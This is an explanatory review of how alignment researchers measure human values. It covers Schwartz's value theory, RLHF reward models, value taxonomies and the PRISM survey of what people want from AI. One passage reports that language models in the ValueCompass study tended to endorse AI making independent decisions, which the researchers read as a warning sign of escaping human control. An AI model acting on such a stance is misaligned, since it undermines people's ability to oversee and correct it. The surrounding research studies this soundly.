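# Human values in AI alignment research: what studies of people's values and preferences have found

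## What is a human value, and how do AI researchers try to measure one?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Researchers and AI companies often describe the goal as making AI follow human values, which raises the question of what people value and how a developer could find out. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people, studied their conversations with AI systems, and recorded which of two AI answers they choose. Much of this work borrows from psychologists, who have measured values since the 1930s.

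*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of "value alignment" vary widely and that some papers give none. Some researchers use the term to mean that a machine and a person should pursue the same numerical objective, while others mean that the rules a system follows should fit the values of the people around it.

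### Values, preferences, beliefs and attitudes

Suppose an accountant has two job offers, one in a distant city that pays much more and one in the town where her parents live.

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations. An accountant who values her family's welfare, for example, would consider it when planning a holiday or deciding whether to lend her brother money. A preference is a ranking of one option above another in a particular choice, such as a job near home over one farther away. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study of how well a chatbot can infer people's values, draws the same distinction and separates both from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true. The accountant may prefer the job near home because she believes her father's health is failing. If she learns that he is well, her preference may change even though her values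 have not.

An attitude is a like or dislike of a specific thing, such as big cities. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) point out in *Attitudes and Values*, a review of the psychological research, that attitudes can be positive or negative, whereas values are mostly positive, more abstract and closer to a person's sense of who they are.

A preference doesn't reliably show which value is behind it. Two accountants could both take a job in the city, one because she wants to get ahead and the other because she wants to send money to her parents.

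### Schwartz's circle and questionnaire

In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach proposed an influential list of 36 human values, which Steinert (2023) describes in *Psychology and Value*. Eighteen were "terminal" values, or desirable end states, such as self-respect and pleasure. The other 18 were "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. Rokeach thought that everyone holds all 36 but ranks them differently. His list doesn't show how the values affect one another, for instance whether pursuing pleasure makes courage harder.

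Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed a theory of values in 1992 that is now the most widely used in the psychology of values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats his definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. "Trans-situational" means that the goal carries over from one situation to the next. Values vary in importance because most people care about both family and success, for example, but differ in which they put first when the two conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, but notice them when an action would serve one value at the expense of another.

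The original theory has ten values:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (novelty and excitement)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (status and control over people or resources)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules)
- tradition (respect for customs and religion)
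- benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to)
- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

Schwartz arranged them in a circle, roughly in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle also has four larger regions, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence, meaning concern for others. *Basic Human Values*, an earlier overview by Schwartz, gives an example close to the accountant's conflict, in which seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping people who need one's help. The two values conflict in single acts, but over a lifetime she can serve both, for example by working in the city for five years and then moving home.

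The circle also makes the theory testable. Suppose people who value universalism most are the most likely to vote for a left-wing party, and those who value security most are the least likely. The correlation between holding a value and voting for that party should then fall with each step around the circle from universalism to security.

Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange with no natural border, so researchers can divide it into as many parts as they find useful. In 2012, Schwartz and his co-authors divided it into 19, splitting security, for example, into personal safety and the stability of society. Separating the two could help researchers predict people's opinions. In earlier work in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for a stable society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did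 not predict it at all.

Researchers measure the 19 values with a questionnaire of 57 sentences, three for each value. Each sentence describes an imaginary person, as in "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and researchers average the three answers for each value. The questionnaire never uses the word "value", whereas an earlier survey asked people to rate 57 abstract values directly and worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling. The scale has four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity because people tend to think it respectable to hold values and so choose high ratings.

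Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested 32 language versions of the questionnaire on 53,472 people. Fifteen of the 19 values passed their test of reliability in the vast majority of groups, meaning the three answers for a value were consistent enough to count as one measurement. Across the groups, the values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. This is strong evidence for the structure of the theory but weaker support for ranking countries by their average scores. People in different countries may use the answer scale differently, and Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that such comparisons can be biased.

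A high score also doesn't show what the value means to the person who holds it. Hanel and co-workers asked people in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations in which a value such as equality is relevant. Some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women or of ending racism. It was rare for more than half the participants in a country to mention the same example. Two people with identical benevolence scores could disagree about whether caring for their parents means living nearby or paying for a good nurse.

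AI researchers have still adopted the questionnaire. Yun and colleagues chose it because the theory is meant to apply across cultures, values are fairly stable over a lifetime, and the questionnaire had already been extensively tested. Other researchers have drawn up lists of values specifically for AI.

### How human judgements enter AI training

Training relies on a different kind of evidence, people's comparisons or ratings of an AI model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this evidence to train the model to produce answers that people favour. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still updates, divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to build a reward model, which predicts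 how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

Suppose the accountant asks a chatbot which job to take, and the chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A compares the salaries and living costs. Reply B asks how often she hopes to see her parents. An annotator, often a paid worker, picks the better reply. The annotator may rate them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly record only which reply won. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

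The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the reward, for each answer. The standard way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the rewards of the two replies are rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. When A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

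Researchers fit the model by adjusting the rewards until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picked A and 1.31 when the annotator picked B. Wrong predictions get a larger penalty the more confident they are. Training lowers the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

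The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Lambert points out that the data are also relative, since the preferred answer only has to be better than the one it was compared with, and both can be wrong.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Current models also learn from example answers and from tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. In some projects, other AI models supply some or all of the comparisons.

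The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions about people, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four. The first is that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that a single number captures everything that makes an answer good. The third is that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice. The fourth is that comparisons are independent of one another and don't depend on who is judging.

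Real choices break these assumptions. Suppose the accountant has three job offers. She picks the first over the second for its pay, the second over the third because it is nearer her parents, and the third over the first because the work is more interesting. Her choices form a circle, so no set of three rewards can reproduce them. The model also restricts choices that don't form a circle. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair has a reward gap of about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the model has to predict that people will choose A over C 88% of the time, whatever they actually do.

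Poo
ling people's choices can also hide disagreement between them. A 73% win rate for A could come from 100 annotators who all lean mildly towards A, or from 73 who are certain of A and 27 who are certain of B. The fitted gap is about 1 in both cases, but in the second the reward model will always rank A above B, against the minority's preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden groups, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a score fitted to pooled data is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on whom the developers sampled and how the fitting procedure weighs their answers.

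Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether annotators have a preference to report at all. They accept that RLHF works reasonably well when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the criterion the same way. On contested matters, however, an annotator may have no settled view and form one on the spot, and people do not always give the same answer twice.

### What people say and what they choose

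A stated preference is what a person says they want or consider important, while a revealed preference is what their choices or ratings suggest they want. If the accountant tells a friend that nothing matters more than family and then signs the contract in the city, her stated and revealed preferences conflict.

She may still have been sincere. She may have debts, or the job near home may have had no room for promotion. Schwartz notes in his overview that circumstances make some values easier to act on than others. Parents of young children, for example, have to limit risky adventures however much they value excitement. A person's choice therefore depends on the available options and their drawbacks, as well as on the person's values.

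Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to disclose their values or preferences. Studies of AI and human values mainly use five such procedures.

Rating scales, including Schwartz's, let researchers compare thousands of people on identical questions, but people can rate everything highly and can only rate what is on the list. A rating of how important honesty is counts as a stated preference, while a rating of a particular AI answer counts as a revealed one. Open questions show what comes to mind without prompting, but an omission proves little, since people might leave out honesty because they take it for granted. In interviews, researchers can ask people why they chose as they did and what "family" means to them. However, interviews take hours, so samples are small, and people may give reasons they worked out afterwards.

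Unlike a scale, a paired choice forces a trade-off, and paired choices are the evidence most used to train reward models. They show which option a person chose but not why. Conversations with AI show people dealing with their own problems instead of a researcher's, but people ask chatbots about only some of what they care about. Yun and colleagues combined several of these methods. Twenty people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month, an AI model predicted their answers to the 57-item questionnaire from the chats, and the researchers then interviewed each person for two hours. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well but tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

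The choice of method depends partly on which question a study is asking, because "human values" often refers to different things. Schwartz's questionnaire asks what people value in life, while other studies ask how people want AI to behave. The answers can differ. An accountant choosing between two jobs may put family first and still want a chatbot to set out the drawbacks of both jobs and keep its opinion to itself, though she would be hurt if her sister did the same. People's comparisons of AI answers provide evidence about how people want AI to behave, but there is some uncertainty about whose wishes they record. Lambert considers it an open question whether paid annotators, who work from written instructions, follow those instructions or their own values.

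Researchers can also study which values an AI's answers express from the text alone, for example by counting how often a chatbot recommends putting career ahead of family. The count describes the model and its training. To learn whether the accountant shares the chatbot's priorities, or wants it to have them, researchers would still need evidence from her.

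## Which values appear on the lists that researchers use?

Researchers need a list of values before they can count how often a chatbot puts career ahead of family, or ask people whether it should. Some adapt a list from psychology to AI. Others label the values they find in text, such as training data or app reviews. The lists range from seven categories to more than 20,000 labels.

### Lists that start from Schwartz's theory

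In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed which values alignment researchers had studied. They selected 411 papers from 34,213 publications on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction, published between January 2019 and January 2024, and a team of 13 researchers coded them. They matched the values in these papers to Schwartz's ten types and added two types for values that didn't fit. These are usability, meaning how well an AI tool works for the person using it, and human-likeness, meaning resemblance to human intelligence and behaviour. The resulting taxonomy has 69 example values in 12 types.

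| Type | Examples from alignment papers | Examples with no paper cited |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | privacy, creativity, factuality, freedom | |
| Stimulation | a varied life | daring, an exciting life |
| Hedonism | | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | capability, accuracy, intelligence | ambition |
| Power | authority, wealth | social recognition, public image |
| Security | mutual benefit | family security, national security, health |
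| Conformity | politeness, self-discipline | obedience, honouring elders |
| Tradition | moderation, religious belief | humility, respect for tradition |
| Benevolence | helpfulness, honesty, empathy | loyalty, meaning in life |
| Universalism | fairness, equality, democracy | protecting the environment, wisdom |
| Usability (added) | accessibility, personalisation | |
| Human-likeness (added) | transparency, autonomy, awareness | |

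By this count, some of the 411 alignment papers examined fairness, honesty and helpfulness, but none examined loyalty, family security or protecting the environment. These gaps show what researchers chose to work on, which may differ from what people care about. The count is approximate. For example, the review's table lists no paper on health, but its text cites a study of mental health.

Some values are grouped oddly. Transparency comes under human-likeness, although someone who asks a chatbot to explain its reasoning may want it to be clearer than a person. Accuracy comes under achievement, next to productivity, while factuality comes under self-direction, next to privacy. A researcher who reported only totals for the 12 types would split requests for correct answers between achievement and self-direction.

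Several of the same researchers then turned the taxonomy into a questionnaire called ValueCompass. *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The team enlarged the collection to 518 papers and had the language model GPT-4o summarise the values in each, and the lead author checked the summaries. Two colleagues removed every value that Schwartz's theory already covered or that did not meet his definition. Eleven values remained: customisation, economic impact, resilience, utility, prudence, truthfulness, collaboration, collectivism, interpretability, autonomy and awareness. Adding 58 values from Schwartz brought the total to 69. The team worried that rating so many would tire people, so they merged similar values, which left 49 statements for 72 people to rate.

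Unlike the items in Schwartz's questionnaire, every ValueCompass statement describes how AI should behave. The statement for "wealth" is that AI should earn money for its developers, and the one for "choose own goals" is that AI should make independent decisions. The language models in the study tended to agree with this second statement and people tended to disagree, which Shen and colleagues took as a warning that models might escape human control. But someone may reject the statement because she wants to make her own decisions, so the result doesn't show that people care little about choosing their own goals.

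In the latest version, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *ValueCompass*, dropped the 11 AI values and used 56 of Schwartz's. They recruited 112 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, India, Germany and France. Each person read one of four scenarios:

- A novelist uses AI to help describe her characters.
- A teacher uses AI that monitors students' faces for signs of attention.
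- A social worker uses AI to help decide what housing aid a family should get.
- A doctor uses AI to help diagnose a patient.

People then rated how far they agreed that the AI should align with each value, or marked the value as irrelevant. Five language models answered the same questions: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked the models each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

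People agreed with more of the values than DeepSeek-R1 did. Both wanted AI to be "capable" and "successful", but they differed widely on preserving a person's public image and on national security, which people often endorsed and the models largely rejected. It's unclear what either answer means in practice. National security has little to do with a novelist's characters, so a person who endorses it in that context may be approving of national security in general.

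Shen and colleagues summarised the match between people and models with an "alignment rate". DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 0.529, and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, 0.405. For this rate, the researchers reduced every average rating to "agree" or "disagree", coded "disagree" as 1, and calculated an F1 score. In its usual form, this score measures how well a model's ratings identify the values that people reject, not the share of values on which people and models agree.

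Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10. The model's rejections include 80% of the values that people reject, but only 40% of its rejections match theirs. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two figures, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.53. Yet the model and the people agree on 42 of the 56 values, or 75%.

All five models had their lowest alignment rate in India, between 0.235 and 0.345. Only four people in each country rated each scenario, so one unusual respondent could shift an average considerably. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that answers vary with the setting than that any particular country differs from the others. Developers have since replaced these models several times.

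Open questions at the end of the survey asked people to describe in their own words what AI should uphold. Twenty-seven mentioned fairness, 19 trustworthiness, 10 accuracy, 8 transparency and 7 privacy. The list of 56 values includes equality and responsibility, which are close to fairness and trustworthiness, but nothing that clearly corresponds to the other three. The earlier list of 49 covered all three.

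### Labelling training data and everyday situations

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, asked which values appear in the datasets that developers use for RLHF. They took their categories from academic journals rather than from the datasets.

One group of researchers searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value" and selected 120 articles with some bearing on AI. They decided which value was most prominent in each article and grouped these values into seven categories.

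Five researchers used the categories to label 6,501 items from a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators had chosen between two versions of a conversation with an AI assistant. The shares were:

- information seeking, for immediate practical use: 37%
- wisdom and knowledge, for deeper understanding: 31%
- duty and accountability: 10%
- civility and tolerance: 8%
- empathy and helpfulness: 6%
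- well-being and peace: 6%
- justice, human rights and animal rights: 3%

The team then trained a small language model on these labels and used it to label the whole Anthropic dataset and two others. When they checked 500 of its labels by hand, 84% were correct. Wisdom and knowledge was the largest category in all three datasets, making up about 34% of the Anthropic data, 67% of a dataset of answers written by GPT-4, and 78% of WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of questions and answers. Justice and rights made up less than 2% of each. Obi and colleagues concluded that models trained on such data may do poorly in situations that require empathy or democratic reasoning.

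That conclusion may be right, but the labels seem to reflect what users asked about more than what annotators valued. The researchers put a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking, and one about which branch of the military is largest under wisdom and knowledge. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, so finding a clinic is a task rather than a value.

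A reward model learns from the difference between the answer that annotators chose and the one they rejected. In the Anthropic data, the chosen and rejected conversations had almost the same mix of values. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. The labelling model read at most 128 tokens of each conversation, or roughly 100 words. The two versions usually differ only in the last reply, so the model may often have stopped before reaching the part that annotators were judging. For WebGPT, the team labelled each question together with only the first of its two answers, whether or not annotators had preferred it.

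In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties relevant to each of 31,000 situations. They filtered these from 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the public demonstration of Delphi, an AI system that makes moral judgements. GPT-4 also explained each value, right or duty and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or able to do either. The researchers define a value as a good or ideal that people pursue, a right as a claim that a person has on others, and a duty as an obligation that a person owes.

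The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has about 218,000 entries. Many of them repeat, leaving about 4,200 distinct values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. The labels for a single situation can conflict. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty is a reason against the lie and the friend's well-being is a reason for it.

People supplied the situations, and GPT-4 wrote all the values, rights and duties. To check its output, the researchers showed a tenth of the dataset to paid online workers, and three workers judged each entry. All three approved 91% of the entries, and all three agreed with GPT-4's label of support or opposition in 87% of cases. The workers could also add anything missing, but did so only 0.35% of the time. In a second study, 613 people from varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with 683 of the entries, and the researchers found no statistically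 significant differences between groups.

These checks are good evidence that the entries are sensible, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because approving a reasonable suggestion is much easier than thinking of a missing one. More reassuringly, the researchers extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches in the dataset for all but one. All 613 people in the second study lived in the United States, and a failure to detect group differences doesn't prove that there are none.

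Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a family of models that list the values at stake in a situation and score how relevant each one is. Evaluators preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's about 58% of the time, but Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly with human judgement. When 18 people judged each of 700 entries, the correlation between Kaleido's score and the share of people who found an entry relevant was 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the version. Because Kaleido was trained on GPT-4's labels, it mostly learned which values GPT-4 would mention.

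### Lists for designing software

Designers listed values for technology long before chatbots became common. Value sensitive design is a method for considering human values throughout the design of a technology. Its founder, Batya Friedman, worked with Peter Kahn and Alan Borning to list 13 values that computer systems often affect: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. They offered the list as a starting point and acknowledged that it was incomplete.

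A designer can use the list to come up with questions about a product. Someone building a careers chatbot might ask whether it should remember the accountant's salary (privacy) and whether she has agreed to that (informed consent). The list suits this purpose because it names things that software can damage. It is less useful for describing everything a person values, since it has no entry for achievement or tradition.

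In *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2021) analysed 22,119 reviews of 12 apps, including TikTok, Minecraft and a parking payment app, to find which values users believed the apps had violated. They built a dictionary of 50 of Schwartz's values, with synonyms and antonyms for each, and combined it with software that scores how negative a text is. One reviewer complained that an app had signed users up to a subscription without making this clear and gave them no way to cancel. The researchers treated such complaints as violations of honesty and self-direction.

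The program flagged 26.5% of the reviews. On reviews that two researchers had labelled by hand, 69% of its flags were correct, and it found 83% of the violations. If those rates hold for the full set, the true share of reviews reporting a violation is closer to 22%. Benevolence and self-direction were the most commonly violated value types, while conformity and tradition were the least. Users may still care about tradition, since a parking app, for example, has few opportunities to violate it.

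### One request under three lists

Suppose the accountant describes her two job offers to a chatbot and adds, "Be accurate but kind, and let me decide." The table shows one reasonable way to code her request using ValueCompass's 49 statements, Value Imprint's seven categories and labels like those in ValuePrism.

| Part of the request | ValueCompass (first version) | Value Imprint | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|
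| "Be accurate" | factuality or truthfulness | information seeking | honesty (value), truthfulness (duty) |
| "but kind" | helpfulness or politeness | empathy and helpfulness | her well-being (value) |
| "let me decide" | no close match | justice and rights | autonomy (right) |

ValueCompass lists accuracy twice, as factuality under self-direction and as truthfulness under usability. It uses the same statement for both, that AI should "rely on accurate, verifiable facts". Two careful coders could therefore interpret a request for accurate information in the same way and still record different values.

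"Let me decide" is harder to match. ValueCompass includes autonomy, but its statement for that value is that AI should operate without human control. A coder who matched her words to the names of the values without reading the statements would record nearly the opposite of what she wants. The closest statements are that AI should adapt to human preferences and that it should do as it is told, but neither covers her wish to make the choice herself. In value sensitive design, autonomy means the user's own ability to decide. That list also includes courtesy, which matches "kind", but has nothing for "accurate".

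Value Imprint has a category for each part of the request, with autonomy included under rights. However, its researchers gave each conversation only one label. The accountant mainly wants help comparing two jobs, so they would probably have chosen information seeking, and her requests for kindness and control would not have been counted. A dataset of a thousand messages like hers could appear to contain almost no empathy or autonomy.

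Labels like ValuePrism's can keep all three parts and show how they conflict. The researcher would have to turn the person's request into an action, such as "telling someone that the job she wants pays too little to cover her debts". Honesty supports telling her, while her well-being might count against it. But the next person's request might produce "truthfulness" and "the right to self-determination" instead, so the researcher would have to decide which labels mean the same thing before counting anything.

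All three lists also omit which value should give way when two conflict, because they record only which values are present. The accountant wants an accurate answer, delivered kindly, but she would presumably be annoyed by a chatbot that hid the salary figures to spare her feelings.

### Should researchers fix the list in advance?

The main argument for a fixed list is that it makes results comparable. If two studies use the same categories, their results can't differ because one study has a category that the other lacks. With a fixed list, researchers can also ask people and language models the same questions, as ValueCompass did, or apply old categories to new data. For example, researchers have since used ValueCompass's categories to code what participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's views and ratings of AI, wrote about how AI should behave.

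Comparability also requires coders to use the list in the same way. After discussing the categories at length and practising together, the five Value Imprint researchers scored 0.85 for agreement on a test set of 200 items, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Whose Values?*, 1,079 people labelled 5,211 social media posts with Schwartz's values. They often disagreed with one another and with language models. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trained coders agree partly because they have learned a shared convention, and that readers who haven't learned it may see other values in the same words.

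The main argument against a fixed list is that it limits what a study can find. People who took the latest ValueCompass survey could rate "detachment" and "a world of beauty", but could mention accuracy only because the researchers had added open questions. The app-review program can't detect a value whose synonyms are missing from its dictionary. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are mainly Western and that different categories might lead to a different reading of the same data.

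Researchers can instead collect labels first and group them afterwards, as Anthropic did when it extracted values from conversations with its model Claude. This makes it easier to find unexpected values, but someone still has to decide whether "kind" and "polite" are one value or two. If researchers publish the original labels along with the groups, others can group them differently.

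## What do people say they want from AI when asked an open question?

Some researchers ask people to describe what they want from AI in their own words instead of using a fixed list of values. PRISM, an academic dataset from 2023, includes 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI should behave. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic interviewed about 80,000 of its users about what they want AI to do for them.

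### The PRISM dataset

Datasets for training reward models usually record which answer an annotator chose but little about the annotator. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to a profile of the person who gave it. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

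Prolific could supply samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers set a quota of at least 300 people for each country. Outside those two countries, Prolific's members are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar number of participants.

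Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their experience with language models and how important they considered qualities such as factuality and creativity. About 84% had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. They answered two of the questions in free text, describing their own values and guiding principles, and how they would instruct an AI to behave. For the first, they were invited to think of what they would teach their children or look for in a friend.

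When people described their own values, they often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. In their instructions to an AI, they often asked for factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. The answers may differ partly because people have no reason to ask a chatbot for some qualities they admire in a friend, such as hard work.

After the survey, participants talked to AI models. The researchers asked for six conversations each: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community. Each conversation had the same steps:

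1. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 answered it.
2. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it.
3. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn, and the participant rated both.
4. At the end, the participant rated the winning model on qualities like those in the survey, explained what had mattered in choosing it, and commented on the whole conversation.

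PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. The instructions strongly affected what people discussed. When participants could choose any topic, they tended to ask about recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked to discuss something important, they turned more to relationships, job searches and religion. When asked for something controversial, they turned more to abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. PRISM therefore contains more contentious material than everyday chatbot use.

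Although participants were born in 75 countries, the sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. Everyone wrote in English, and people who do paid online tasks may differ in other ways from the people around them. Because participants chose their own topics, two people's ratings of the same model are usually about different questions. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the ratings provide little evidence about long answers. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier, and some of the participants' requests may be complaints about faults that newer models no longer have.

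### Instructions to an AI

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM participants wrote. The survey asked for two to five sentences on the "characteristics, personality traits or features" that an AI should always have. It also invited participants to name anything they didn't want to see, and to say whether the AI should behave differently in different settings, such as professional help and storytelling.

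Answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the entire survey in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as what occurred to people first.

One researcher read all the answers and labelled 400 of them without a preset list of labels. The team then had a language model build a list from the answers, but its labels became too broad or repetitive as it read more. They settled on the value categories from ValueCompass, adding labels for simulating human behaviour and for seeking a relationship with the user. They also redefined "social order" to mean guardrails, or limits on what an AI will say or help with, and broadened "influential" to include bias. For each value in an answer, the researcher recorded 1 if the person requested it, −1 if they requested the opposite, and 0 if the request was mixed or unclear.

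A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. The two agreed only moderately, with a kappa (a score for agreement beyond chance) of 0.49. For example, if two coders each found a value in 20 out of 100 answers, a kappa of about 0.5 would mean that they had 12 answers in common and that each picked 8 that the other did not. Both would report that 20% of people requested the value, despite disagreeing about 16 of the answers.

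Much of the disagreement between the two researchers came from consistent differences in how they understood certain labels, such as "helpful" and "customisation", so another coder might have reported noticeably different shares for these. A language model also labelled all 1,500 answers. Its agreement with the first researcher was similar, at 0.51, and nine of its ten most frequent values matched hers. But she had seen the model's labels before she did her own full coding, which makes this agreement weaker confirmation of her results.

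The table shows the ten most requested values and the three that attracted the most opposition.

| Value | What people asked for | Requested | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | facts, accuracy, neutrality | 729 (49%) | 0 |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | kindness, patience, support | 348 (23%) | 6 |
| Utility | useful information, help with tasks | 334 (22%) | 0 |
| Politeness | respect, no harsh language | 331 (22%) | 4 |
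| Safety ("national security, family") | no harm to users or others | 319 (21%) | 0 |
| Interpretability | clear language, openness about sources | 291 (19%) | 1 |
| Prudence | admitting doubt, asking questions | 276 (18%) | 0 |
| Customisation | adapting to the user or setting | 183 (12%) | 17 |
| Equality and social justice | fairness, no discrimination | 173 (12%) | 0 |
| Diversity | several viewpoints, respect for cultures | 155 (10%) | 1 |
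| Human-likeness | natural conversation, empathy | 131 (9%) | 76 (5%) |
| Guardrails ("social order") | limits on harmful content | 106 (7%) | 38 (3%) |
| Influence | taking a side, persuading users | 12 (1%) | 265 (18%) |

Nearly half the participants asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things. That is probably true, but the low figures also depend on how finely the list divides people's requests. "Be helpful" could count as either helpfulness or utility, and a request to admit uncertainty counted as both prudence and interpretability. Merging overlapping labels would leave fewer values, some with higher shares.

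People sometimes asked for things they could have taken for granted. For example, 22% asked for politeness, which surprised the researchers because most chatbots are already polite.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that nobody requested nine of the values, including forgiveness, inner harmony, self-respect and a sense of belonging, but their table lists ten with no positive mention. The tenth is democracy. Several of these values, such as belonging, are goals for a person's own life and have little to do with how a chatbot behaves.

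### What "truthful" meant

Most of the people who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual", "accurate" or "correct" and did not elaborate. Those who did had different ideas about how an AI should arrive at the truth:

- Some wanted it to gather information from all sides and let users form their own opinions.
- Some wanted it to cite reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect a consensus of experts.
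- A smaller group pointed to science or to processes such as peer review and fact-checking.
- Some wanted facts even if they were unpopular, and objected to "political correctness" or censorship.

It was also common to ask that an AI admit when it does not know something instead of making up an answer.

These ideas lead to the same answer on many questions, such as what the capital of France is. But if someone asks whether COVID vaccines are safe, an answer that cites health agencies might satisfy a person who trusts expert consensus and seem like censorship to one who wants unpopular truths. One PRISM participant asked about this and considered the factually correct replies propaganda.

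Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such different ideas of truth. But most people gave only a word or two, so it's unclear how common each idea is, or how many people would stick to theirs if an interviewer asked them about a particular case.

People who want accurate answers may also fail to recognise them. The researchers checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, most of which were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Twelve answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but training a model on ratings like these could make it less accurate even if every rater wanted the truth.

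Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also see the errors that newer models still make as a sign that current training methods fail to identify what people want. But developers may know that people want accuracy and not yet know how to build a model that never makes things up.

### Human-like behaviour, guardrails and influence

To find the values people disagreed about most, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted the people who requested each value and those who opposed it, then divided the smaller count by all mentions of the value. The score is 0.5 when the two sides are equal and 0 when one side is empty. Human-like behaviour scored 0.33 and guardrails 0.23. Influence scored 0.04 because nearly everyone who mentioned it opposed it.

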